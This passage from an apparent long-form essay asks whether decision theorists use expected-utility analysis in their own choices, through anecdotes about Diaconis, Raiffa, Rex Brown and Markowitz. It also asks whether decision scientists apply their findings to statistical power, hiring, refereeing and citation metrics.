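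The most awkward problem is that people who always defer to a formula may lose the skill to notice when it fails. Recht warns of this loss of skill, and Emanuel and colleagues raise the same concern about doctors. Losing that skill would undermine the main safeguard that human oversight is supposed to provide. An admissions office could reduce the risk by asking its interviewer to write down a prediction for each applicant before seeing the formula's. This would take a few minutes per applicant and keep the interviewer in practice. For the students it admitted, the office could later use their marks to check which prediction had been closer whenever the two disagreed.

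## Do decision theorists use their methods in their own lives?

An admissions office can keep records and check whether its interviewer or its formula did better. Someone choosing between two jobs has no such records and will see how only one of the jobs turns out. For choices like this, decision theorists recommend *decision analysis*, which means writing down the options, probabilities and values and computing which option scores highest. The usual score is *expected utility*. To calculate it, you rate how good each possible outcome would be (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the products for each option. A popular anecdote suggests that the people who teach this method don't trust it with their own decisions.

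### "Come on, this is serious"

Persi Diaconis, a statistician at Stanford, described in a December 2002 talk how he had once struggled to decide whether to move to Harvard and had bored his friends with the question (Diaconis 2003, *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*). One of them pointed out that he was a leading decision theorist and suggested that he list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. Without thinking, he answered, "Come on, Sandy, this is serious."

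Diaconis thought his friends' rules of thumb, such as finishing whichever job is nearest done, were more useful than the theory. He also recalled that Tversky used to order in restaurants by asking his wife, "Barbara? What do I want?" But he ended the talk by saying that he should have followed the friend's advice and made the list, if only to find out what he really wanted. He quoted a verse by the Danish poet Piet Hein about tossing a coin when you can't choose, which helps because you notice which side you are hoping for while the coin is in the air, not because the coin decides for you.

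Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, denied a similar story about himself. In 1957 he was at Columbia University and had an offer from Harvard. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) reports a rumour that a colleague teased him for finding the decision hard and that he replied, "this is for real!" He says he never gave that reply. Neither university was better on everything he cared about, so he and his wife Estelle compared the two on ten objectives, and "Harvard won easily". In an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, he described how they scored and weighted the objectives, then lived with the choice for a week before committing.

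Raiffa describes a linear model with ten cues, whose weights came from the couple's own values instead of past data. It used no probabilities, so strictly speaking he didn't calculate his expected utility either. The week's wait served a similar purpose to Hein's coin, since it gave the Raiffas time to notice if they disliked the answer.

The anecdote was circulating before Diaconis gave his talk. In August 2002, Kay (2002), in *Rational decision making (FT Summer School)*, told it as a "possibly apocryphal" story about a business school professor. In *Gut Feelings*, Gigerenzer tells it about a professor at Columbia with an offer from a rival university. Raiffa was in that situation, but the professor's reply is almost the one Diaconis remembers giving. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Rationality*, calls the anecdote a "true story" that Gigerenzer loves to tell, and ends it with the reply.

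Marginal Revolution's *Taking expected utility theory seriously, or, A story about Tyler* (2004) tells a less famous story with the opposite ending. An economist torn between two careers asked a colleague, Tyler Cowen, for advice, and Cowen said to calculate the expected utility of both. The economist had always taken the theory as a description of how people behave, and wondered if this was a joke. But with some numbers on paper the better choice became clear, and the economist made it without feeling conflicted. Of three people who describe their own career decisions, two used numbers and were glad they did, and the third wished he had.

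### A hip and a suspected cancer

Rex Brown spent about fifty years applying decision analysis for governments, firms and private individuals. In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012), he describes several of his own decisions, including some that went badly. In 1989, aged 55, he had to choose between replacing an arthritic hip at once and waiting about ten years. His impulse was to have the operation, but his surgeon advised waiting.

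Brown gives a possible set of numbers for one part of the argument. Suppose that there is a 40% chance that an early operation will have to be repeated. Life after a repeat operation gets a utility of 50, life after a single successful operation gets 90, and ten more years of waiting in pain gets 60. The expected utility of operating now is then

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74

which is more than 60, so he should operate. The result doesn't depend much on the 40%, because operating would remain the better option until the chance of a repeat reached 75%. This is just as well, since elsewhere in the essay Brown works out the same chance as 18%. He assumed a 20% chance that he would jolt the new hip, a 50% risk of a repeat operation if he did, and a 10% risk if he didn't.

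Brown used the decision as an exercise in a course for middle-school pupils, who scored each consideration with one to three pluses or minuses instead of exact figures. Most of them voted for the operation, and the surgeon came round to it too. Two months after the operation, Brown took a high-impact aerobics class, which dislodged the new hip. He was still limping painfully twenty years later. By his own figures, operating would have been the better choice even if he had known that he would jolt the hip, because a 50% risk of a repeat still gives 70. But his figures didn't allow for a permanent limp. He had also been confident that he would be careful, which he later put down to wishful thinking, and the method couldn't correct that mistake because it took his beliefs as given.

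In 2011, at 77, Brown told his doctor that he had lost ten pounds in a year. The doctor said this was not unusual and advised keeping an eye on it. Brown had no medical training, but he reasoned along the lines of Bayes's rule. Cancer is more common at his age, and a steady loss of a pound a month seemed very surprising if he was healthy but not at all surprising if he had cancer. He used no numbers, but invented ones show why this was enough to justify tests. If one such man in a hundred has an undetected cancer, and this pattern of weight loss is ten times as common among men with cancer as among men without it, the probability of cancer rises from 1% to about 9%. The tests found an aggressive pancreatic cancer early enough for surgeons to remove it.

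This is a striking success, but it is one case, and a man who reasoned the same way and turned out to be healthy would have had less reason to write about it. Brown writes that formal models mostly reassured people and helped them justify what they already wanted to do, in government and in private life. For example, when a 13-year-old neighbour wanted to turn down a place at a science school, a simple model based on her own judgements supported her choice, and her parents then accepted it.

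Modelling once made Brown's decision worse. He was running late for a class and wondered whether to drive illegally in a lane reserved for cars with several passengers. He calculated that removing a 50% risk of being late was worth a 5% chance of a $50 fine, and took the lane. He realised only afterwards that being stopped would have made him late for certain, and that he disliked breaking the law. He blamed the calculation for distracting him from things he would otherwise have thought of.

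### What the pioneers kept

Brown knew several early decision analysts who had left universities for influential positions, among them a congressman, a financier and an under-secretary of the US Treasury. All of them told him that they never used the method explicitly but had benefited from the training. Kahneman wrote to Brown that around 1973 he and Tversky had expected decision analysis to "conquer the world". His attempt to introduce a version of it at Israel's foreign ministry was an "abject failure", and he had been sceptical ever since. But he added that many of its ideas had become part of good practice.

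Kahneman's remark is about organisations, so it doesn't tell us how he made his own decisions. The former analysts' testimony is more relevant, although people are poor judges of what their training did for them. Richard Zeckhauser, an economist who studied under Raiffa, makes the most enthusiastic claim for the habits of thought. He writes that people who learn to use their own probabilities well will make better medical, financial and personal decisions (Zeckhauser, 2017, *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*). He thinks one of the main benefits is learning not to regret a sound decision that turns out badly. His paper is a tribute to his teacher, and it doesn't compare people who had the training with people who didn't.

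### Half in bonds, half in shares

Economists also cite Markowitz's equal split of his retirement savings as an example of a theorist not using his own method. He explained the split in an interview with the financial journalist Jason Zweig, who quotes him in *What Harry Markowitz Meant*. Markowitz said he should have computed how the returns of different assets had varied together and worked out the best mixes. Instead he imagined his grief if shares soared and he owned none, or if they crashed and he owned nothing else. To minimise his future regret, he put half of his contributions into shares and half into bonds.

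Avantis Investors' *The Unheralded Contributions of Markowitz to Behavioral Portfolio Theory* (2023) dates the interview to 1998. Writers have often got the date of the decision wrong. The Irish Times (2023), for example, says Markowitz split his money after the crash of October 1987. Zweig points out that the decision came 35 years earlier, which puts it around 1952, when Markowitz published his theory. The decision therefore shows a young man who hadn't yet applied a new method to his own savings, rather than one who had lost faith in it. Zweig also rejects the claim that Markowitz went on managing his money by the same principle. Morningstar's *Vale, Harry Markowitz* reports an equal split between shares and municipal bonds in a later portfolio, but an equal split can also be the result of a calculation.

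The story only weakly supports equal splitting as a way to avoid estimating too many numbers. With only two kinds of asset, Markowitz's method needs just five estimates, and he said that he should have made them. He split his money to limit regret, and his choice was close to what a calculation with that aim would recommend. Suppose shares will end up either 20 percentage points ahead of bonds or 20 points behind. Someone with 70% in shares will miss 6 points of gain if shares do well and fall 14 points behind bonds if they do badly. With half in each, the regret is 10 points either way, and any other split makes one of the two regrets larger. Decision theorists call this rule *minimax regret*. Zeckhauser would say that regret shouldn't count at all, so the two men disagree about whether to try to avoid regret, not about whether to calculate.

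### What can these stories show?

Even if all these stories were accurate, there are too few of them to show what decision theorists generally do. People retell the job-offer story because it is funny, and few would retell one about a professor who made a list and followed it. A fair test would be to ask a large sample of decision theorists how they made their last few big decisions, and to ask people in other fields the same question.

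People may leave a method unused because it takes too much effort, not because they think it is wrong. Brown mentions a rule of thumb, which he credits to the decision analyst Ronald Howard, that improving a decision is worth about 1% of what is at stake. That excuses Tversky in the restaurant but not a professor with a job offer. If the choice is worth $500,000 over a career, the rule justifies $5,000 worth of thought, and listing ten objectives takes an evening. The professor's more likely reason is habit, or a dislike of treating one's own life as an exercise.

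Formal methods are sometimes hard to use because people are unsure of the inputs. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, point out that a career choice involves income, satisfaction, working conditions and prestige, and that people may not know how to reduce these to one number. Their preferences can also change with how the options are framed. Someone whose values change from day to day would get different answers and has good reason not to treat any of them as final.

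Other theorists had principled reasons for not always following their own theories. According to Gigerenzer, Leonard Savage, who worked out the axioms behind expected utility, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen things could happen, and his own intuitions about some gambles broke the axioms. The economist Reinhard Selten proved that a chain store facing one new competitor after another should always share the market peacefully. Fighting the last competitor would be pointless because there would be nobody left to deter, so fighting the one before it would be pointless too, and so on back to the first. Selten said that in practice he would fight, to scare off the others. Neither man was inconsistent, since people can accept a theorem about a simplified world without having to follow it outside that world.

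The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, defends decision theory in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025). She argues that many critics confuse a description of how people choose with a standard for judging choices, so people's failure to follow the theory is no objection to it as a standard. If you don't know your utilities, she suggests trying several plausible sets and seeing whether the answer changes. Anyone who calls a decision good or bad is already assuming some goal, and using the theory requires them to state it.

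When a reader told the job-offer story in the comments, Gelman replied that the story misses the point. You can use decision analysis forwards, by stating your assumptions and accepting the recommended option. If you don't want that option, you can also work in reverse, going back through the steps to find out which assumption you don't believe. Diaconis had this second use in mind when he wished he had made the list. Someone who keeps changing the assumptions until the answer feels right will learn nothing, so it helps to write down the weights before seeing the totals, and to change one only for a reason that would have seemed good beforehand.

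Gelman also said that one person's one-off choice is not the ideal use of decision analysis, because the person may not have to justify it to anyone. Companies and governments do have to justify their decisions, and for them the written assumptions are valuable in themselves. The reader answered that much of the research on biases applies the theory to individuals making one-off choices. The complaint is fair when researchers call a choice between gambles a mistake, since the right answer may depend on what the person values. It applies less to the Linda question, whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

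## Do decision scientists apply their findings in their own profession?

Decision scientists have many chances to apply their findings at work. Their departments choose among applicants every year, and they also referee papers, grade students and plan experiments. These decisions come up more often than a choice between Harvard and staying put, which a professor faces once or twice in a career, and they leave better records than decisions in private life.

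### How scientists received four results

In 2006 Hogarth, who had worked with Einhorn on the mathematics of equal weights, described how scientists reacted to four findings. These were that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians, that simple forecasting methods can beat elaborate ones, that equal weights often do as well as fitted ones, and that leaving out information can help. People who care about decisions seem to have good reason to welcome all four, since they offer good predictions for less work.

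Meehl's 1954 book outraged clinicians, who thought it degrading to replace trained professionals with a formula. Holt, the most persistent critic, called Meehl's arguments sound in 1958 but dismissed all of Meehl's comparisons as irrelevant, and he was still publishing his dissent in 2004. The pathologists in Einhorn's cancer study also took offence, although the formula depended on their ratings. When Hogarth asked them about the same data for his doctoral thesis, they first objected to his using it.

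Statisticians also objected in 1979, when Makridakis and Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society that exponential smoothing had forecast better than more sophisticated models. Maurice Priestley replied that if a series follows an ARMA model (the family that Box and Jenkins used) and the forecaster fits it correctly, its forecast "must, by definition, be optimal". This is true, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a sales record follows such a model and has to estimate its weights from a short series. Another commentator said that Makridakis could not be trusted to analyse time series properly. In 1995 Robert Fildes and Makridakis found from citations that theoretical statisticians mostly ignored the forecasting competitions, and in 2005 Makridakis told Hogarth that this had not changed. Later competitions suggest that the theorists were right to keep developing complex methods, which won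 once they had enough data, but they were wrong to answer evidence from actual forecasts with an argument from definition.

Dawes circulated the results on random weights in a research bulletin in 1972. *Psychological Review* then rejected the paper he wrote with Corrigan as "premature", and its referees added that differences in weights matter for describing how judges think. Even if they do, that has no bearing on which weights predict best. At a conference, distinguished listeners told Dawes that the results were "impossible". Other scientists who had heard him speak tried the method on their own data and found that it worked.

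Other researchers had cited the published paper 663 times by February 2005. But when Hogarth checked five standard econometrics textbooks from 1991 to 2000, none mentioned equal weights. A 1986 handbook chapter on the predictive accuracy of models did not mention them either, although Hogarth remembered telling its author, Ray Fair, about them in the 1970s.

Economists have a partial excuse for neglecting equal weights. They often use regression to estimate how much one thing affects another, such as how much an extra year of school adds to wages, and equal weights can't answer that question. The textbooks gave little space to prediction, where equal weights would have been a useful benchmark. Psychologists who construct tests do learn about equal weights, and a standard textbook from 1994 recommends them for practical prediction.

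Hogarth tells a story about the admissions director of a large academic programme. A faculty committee suggested using a statistical model to admit the top 10% of applicants and reject the bottom 10%, which would have saved a fifth of the reading. The director would still have decided the other 80%, but saw the model as an intrusion and disliked no longer being able to claim to have read every file. The model would have changed few of the director's decisions. If, for example, the director admitted half of all applicants and the director's ratings correlated .7 with the model's scores, the director would have accepted about 95% of the model's top tenth anyway.

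Most of the people in these stories were not decision researchers, but Hogarth tested some decision researchers at a 2004 conference at Duke University. His poster described simple environments and decision rules, and he offered $20 for the best guesses about how well the rules would do. Even experienced decision analysts considerably underestimated the simple rules. Hogarth doesn't report how many people entered or how far off they were, but Gigerenzer and Brighton's audiences made the same mistake.

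### Psychologists and small samples

In a survey published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result (*z* = 2.23), and to estimate the chance that a further 10 people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result.

The statistic *z* measures how far a result is from what would be expected with no effect. It grows with the square root of the sample size, so if the first experiment measured the effect exactly, ten people should give a *z* of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The question specified a one-sided test, which requires 1.645, so the chance of success is slightly less than half. The median answer was 85%, and only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. The true chance is probably even lower, because researchers tend to follow up results that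 happened to come out large.

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published in psychology journals for *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research* (2016), and found that psychologists still misjudge power. On average, the 291 psychologists in the first survey expected an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, wanted a power of 80%, and thought about 35 people per group were enough. Such a study has a power of only 35%, and they would need 105 people per group to reach 80%.

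In the second survey, 214 psychologists estimated the power of particular designs. The table shows their average estimates of how many people a two-group study needs in total for 80% power.

| Size of effect, in standard deviations | Psychologists' estimate | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 216 | 788 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 52 |

The psychologists' estimates were good for medium-sized effects but varied too little with the size of the effect. Their errors were largest for small effects, and those who knew more statistics were no more accurate there. Only a minority of the invited psychologists answered either survey, and those who did were probably more interested in statistics than the rest.

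The psychologist Dorothy Bishop suspects that many of her colleagues don't believe advice about statistical power. In her lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, she compares how they react to a statistician's advice on sample size with the stages of grief, from denial to depression, though they may never reach acceptance. She says this evidence is anecdotal. She also notes that people who run clinical trials now widely accept the need for adequate power, so researchers can change their habits.

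Dingledine (2018), in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, gave some of Kahneman and Tversky's classic problems to 44 biomedical researchers at Emory University, from graduate students to professors. On the two-hospitals problem, 41% correctly chose the small hospital, about twice the share among the original undergraduates. Dingledine calls this encouraging but adds that the comparison had only 52% statistical power. The researchers did no better on the Tom W. problem, with Tom renamed Chris. Two-thirds thought he was more likely to work in library science than in business administration, a field that employs 64 times as many Americans.

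In another question, one group read that the American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated. They suggested reasons such as better diets and less stress. A second group read the same about the counties with the highest rates, and suggested reasons such as poor access to doctors and contaminated water. Both descriptions are correct, because small populations more often have extreme rates, both high and low. A few people in the first group noticed this.

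These results show that scientific training doesn't protect people from the errors in the original experiments. They are weaker evidence about how scientists do their work, since a researcher spends much longer on an experiment than on a questionnaire. According to the magazine Cosmos, Dingledine conceded that the study does not show that scientists make the same errors when they plan and evaluate their own projects.

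### Kahneman's own small samples

Kahneman made such an error in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he told readers that they had no choice but to accept the main conclusions of priming research. *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Ulrich Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan, Replicability-Index, 2017) examined 31 studies from 12 articles that he had cited. All 31 had significant results, although their median estimated power was only 57%. With that power, about 13 of them should have failed to reach significance, and the chance that all 31 would succeed is less than one in 30 million. Researchers had evidently left failures unpublished or adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

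Kahneman replied in a comment, which he confirmed to Retraction Watch was his (*I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*). He took no position on the authors' statistical techniques but accepted their basic conclusion. He saw a "special irony" in his mistake, because his first paper with Tversky had warned against trusting small samples and he had "failed to internalize its message". He had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed, but now saw this as a warning, because underpowered studies will sometimes miss even a real effect. He still believed that priming can affect actions, but no longer thought the effects were as large or reliable as he had written.

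Kahneman's trust in the priming studies is the clearest case of a decision scientist ignoring his own finding. He knew the relevant statistics and had helped make the error of trusting small samples famous, but he still made it when he read a persuasive set of studies. Schimmack and his colleagues found the error by comparing the number of significant results with the studies' power, which requires no expertise in priming.

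### Choosing students and colleagues

Dawes (1971), in *A case study of graduate admissions*, studied the committee that chose graduate students for his own psychology department at Oregon. The committee's judgements predicted the faculty's later ratings of students less well than either of two ordinary measures alone. Dawes concluded that the committee made its judgements worse by trying to assess other important qualities. The evidence was thin because the faculty could rate only the few applicants who enrolled.

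He also found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected, without screening out anyone it accepted. This result doesn't depend on the later ratings. The department then adopted a published cut-off, so its decision researchers did apply their own finding, but they used the formula only to reject weak applicants and chose among the rest themselves.

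Evidence about current practice is patchy. In 2014 the Decision Science News post *If you make hiring or admissions decisions, read this* said that impressions from interviews are close to worthless, and that decision researchers had known this for decades. But it also quoted the 2013 review by Kuncel and colleagues, which said that practitioners "in our field", applied psychology, still preferred to combine information in their heads. Organisational psychologists are closer to the evidence on hiring than almost anyone, but in another summary on the same page, Highhouse and John Kostek attribute mild forms of this preference to a sizable minority of them, especially those who assess managers.

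This may be partly because the fields have little contact. Dalal, Bonaccio and colleagues (2010) found in *What If Industrial–Organizational Psychology Decided to Take Workplace Decisions Seriously?* that research on organisations and research on judgement had borrowed little from each other. In their review, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer found that the professional literature on selection hardly discusses how to get organisations to use the evidence.

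The psychologist Tal Yarkoni recalls interviewing for a post at a Canadian university, where a committee member told him that after the interviews the committee would argue for hours and settle on whichever candidate everyone could tolerate. When Yarkoni asked why they didn't score the candidates separately and add up the scores, the answer was, "well, obviously, we don't believe our own methods." He adds that he has never seen a psychology department hire the way research recommends. This is one person's recollection of a conversation more than a decade earlier, and it is similar enough to the job-offer anecdote that it should be treated with the same caution.

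Research on refereeing is older but more systematic. Hogarth cites a 1977 study by Michael Mahoney in which 75 journal reviewers with strong behaviourist views were much harder on manuscripts whose results contradicted those views. Jonathan Koehler later assigned opposing theories to graduate students at random and found that they judged studies more favourably when the results supported their assigned theory. The random assignment rules out the possibility that the students had good earlier reasons for their beliefs.

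A task force of the German Psychological Society has proposed hiring psychologists in two stages. Numerical indicators narrow the field, and a committee then discusses the shortlisted candidates. The follow-up paper, *Responsible Research Assessment II*, turns the task force's principles into a specific proposal for hiring and promotion. The indicator stage resembles Oregon's cut-off. The committee stage could bring back the inconsistency that formulas avoid, unless members score each candidate's work separately before they talk.

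### The opposite complaint

Meehl and Dawes thought that professionals relied too much on intuition, whereas Marewski and Bornmann (2018) complain in *Opium in science and society* that scientists rely too much on numbers. Marewski, a decision scientist, and Bornmann, who studies citation statistics, say that even people who study intuition will not admit to using it to assess their own data and theories, and especially not when grading students, for fear of lawsuits. The paper offers no survey to support this, so it is an insiders' impression.

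There is better evidence that scientists use numbers out of habit. The average article in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2012 contained an estimated 99 *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a value below .05 counts as significant, and researchers often treat that threshold as if it meant the same in every study.

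Dingledine gives an example that shows why it doesn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Studies with 80% power will detect 80 of them, and 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, will also give significant results. Of the 125 significant results, 80 are then correct, or 64%. With 30% power, the studies detect only 30 true effects alongside the same 45 false positives, and only 40% of the significant results are correct. This is the same calculation as in the mammogram example, and a researcher who looks only at the *p*-value is neglecting the base rate.

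Committees use citation counts in a similar way. A researcher's *h-index* is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Marewski and Bornmann point out that the definition is arbitrary, since it could equally have required 2*h* citations. Suppose one researcher has six papers with six citations each, and another has five papers with 20 each. The first has the higher h-index, six to five. If each paper needed 2*h* citations, the second would have the higher index, five to three.

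Citation counts are also low for some important work. For 40 years, other scientists rarely cited William Shockley and Hans Queisser's 1961 paper on the limits of solar cells. Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2013, said he would not get an academic job today because nobody would think him productive enough. These cases don't show how often this happens, or whether a committee reading the same papers would have done better.

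Marewski and Bornmann partly blame the appeal of numbers on Kahneman and Tversky, whose work on errors taught people to distrust judgement. This can't be the whole explanation, because by Marewski and Bornmann's own account psychologists adopted significance tests decades before the first experiments on biases. Governments that want to account for research spending, and companies that sell citation databases, seem more likely causes of the rise of citation counts.

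The two complaints are compatible, because a committee can reach its decision through argument and then quote the winner's h-index in its report. Marewski and Bornmann cite Gigerenzer's observation that many experts invent reasons and figures afterwards to justify a gut feeling. If hiring committees do this, the numbers do not influence the choice, and dropping them from the report would not improve the choice.

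### Simple rules for judging research

Marewski and Bornmann want evaluators to use a set of simple rules in place of a single universal measure. They suggest that scientists cite only papers they have read and understood, and report only statistics they fully understand. They also suggest that evaluators use citation figures only alongside the judgement of experts who have carefully read the papers. In effect, an evaluator would have to know the candidate's field, understand citation data and be competent in statistics.

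Bornmann and Marewski developed the idea in 2019 by treating citation measures as heuristics. Researchers would find out when the h-index leads to sensible judgements, as Gigerenzer's group did for take-the-best, rather than ask whether it is good or bad. Simple citation counts, for instance, may be adequate for comparing people within one field but misleading across fields with different citation habits. Bornmann and Marewski were not recommending citation measures, and Marewski in particular remained rather critical of them.

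The main difficulty is that nobody knows what counts as a right answer. Marewski and Bornmann themselves say that research quality has no external standard, that different definitions of quality would call for different measures, and that nobody can say how much harm it does to overlook a brilliant paper. The case for take-the-best depended on contests with known answers, such as the populations of German cities. Without an agreed outcome, researchers can show that a citation rule is simple but not that it is accurate. If they tested it against expert opinion, the best possible rule would only reproduce the experts' judgements, including their mistakes.

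Scientists also change their behaviour in response to the measures. A researcher who knows that committees count papers can split one study into three, whereas a city doesn't grow because someone uses its football team as a cue to its size. Marewski and Bornmann describe this problem, which makes any fixed citation rule less reliable over time. Their requirement to read the papers is harder to exploit, but they admit that large evaluations would need experts for every publication. They also admit that an institution unwilling to trust citation measures would have to find those experts or give up the evaluation.

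### How good are the excuses?

There is no agreed criterion for a good scientist, which is a good reason not to claim that a formula picks better ones. But some of the other things scientists judge can be checked. A department can look up whether its students finished their degrees, and other laboratories can test reviewers' opinions of an experiment by repeating it. Cosmos describes a project that repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and succeeded with 13. The effects were about half as large on average as in the originals. Journals could ask referees to estimate the chance that a result will hold up, and score those estimates whenever someone repeats the study.

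The lack of a criterion is also no reason to combine information in one's head. A hiring committee can agree on what matters, rate each candidate and add up the ratings, as Denver did when it chose a bullet. This will not prove that the committee has chosen the best candidate, but it will stop one member's dislike of a candidate's joke from counting more than ten years of research.

Academics do get little feedback on their hiring decisions. A department makes few appointments, learns only slowly how they turn out, and seldom follows the people it rejected. But under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expertise, this is a reason to distrust a committee's intuition. It also weakens Marewski and Bornmann's case for expert judgement, since experienced reviewers may recognise sound methods but have had few chances to learn which unusual ideas will succeed.

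Evaluators like to quote numbers because they are legally accountable, and numbers are harder to attack than opinions. A published formula would be at least as easy to defend, so fear of lawsuits can't explain why committees avoid formulas, though it may explain why they don't admit to relying on hunches.

Hogarth's explanation is that scientists mostly protect their reputations, whereas a bank that lends badly loses money. Banks adopted simple credit-scoring models, sometimes with only one or two cues, and companies took the forecasting competitions more seriously than theoretical statisticians did. In principle, a scientist who admits a mistake should gain respect in the long run, as Kahneman did from many readers of his comment, but the admission is embarrassing in the short run.

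Researchers have proposed two ways to make it easier for scientists to concede an argument. In 1984 Willem Hofstee suggested that scientists with rival theories should bet part of their reputation on the result of an experiment run by a third person. Hogarth knew of no one who had tried it. The second is *adversarial collaboration*, in which the rivals agree on the experiments, a neutral researcher runs them, and all of them publish the results together. Kahneman and Hertwig did this with Barbara Mellers in 2001 to settle whether asking about frequencies removes the conjunction fallacy, but afterwards they still disagreed about what the results meant.
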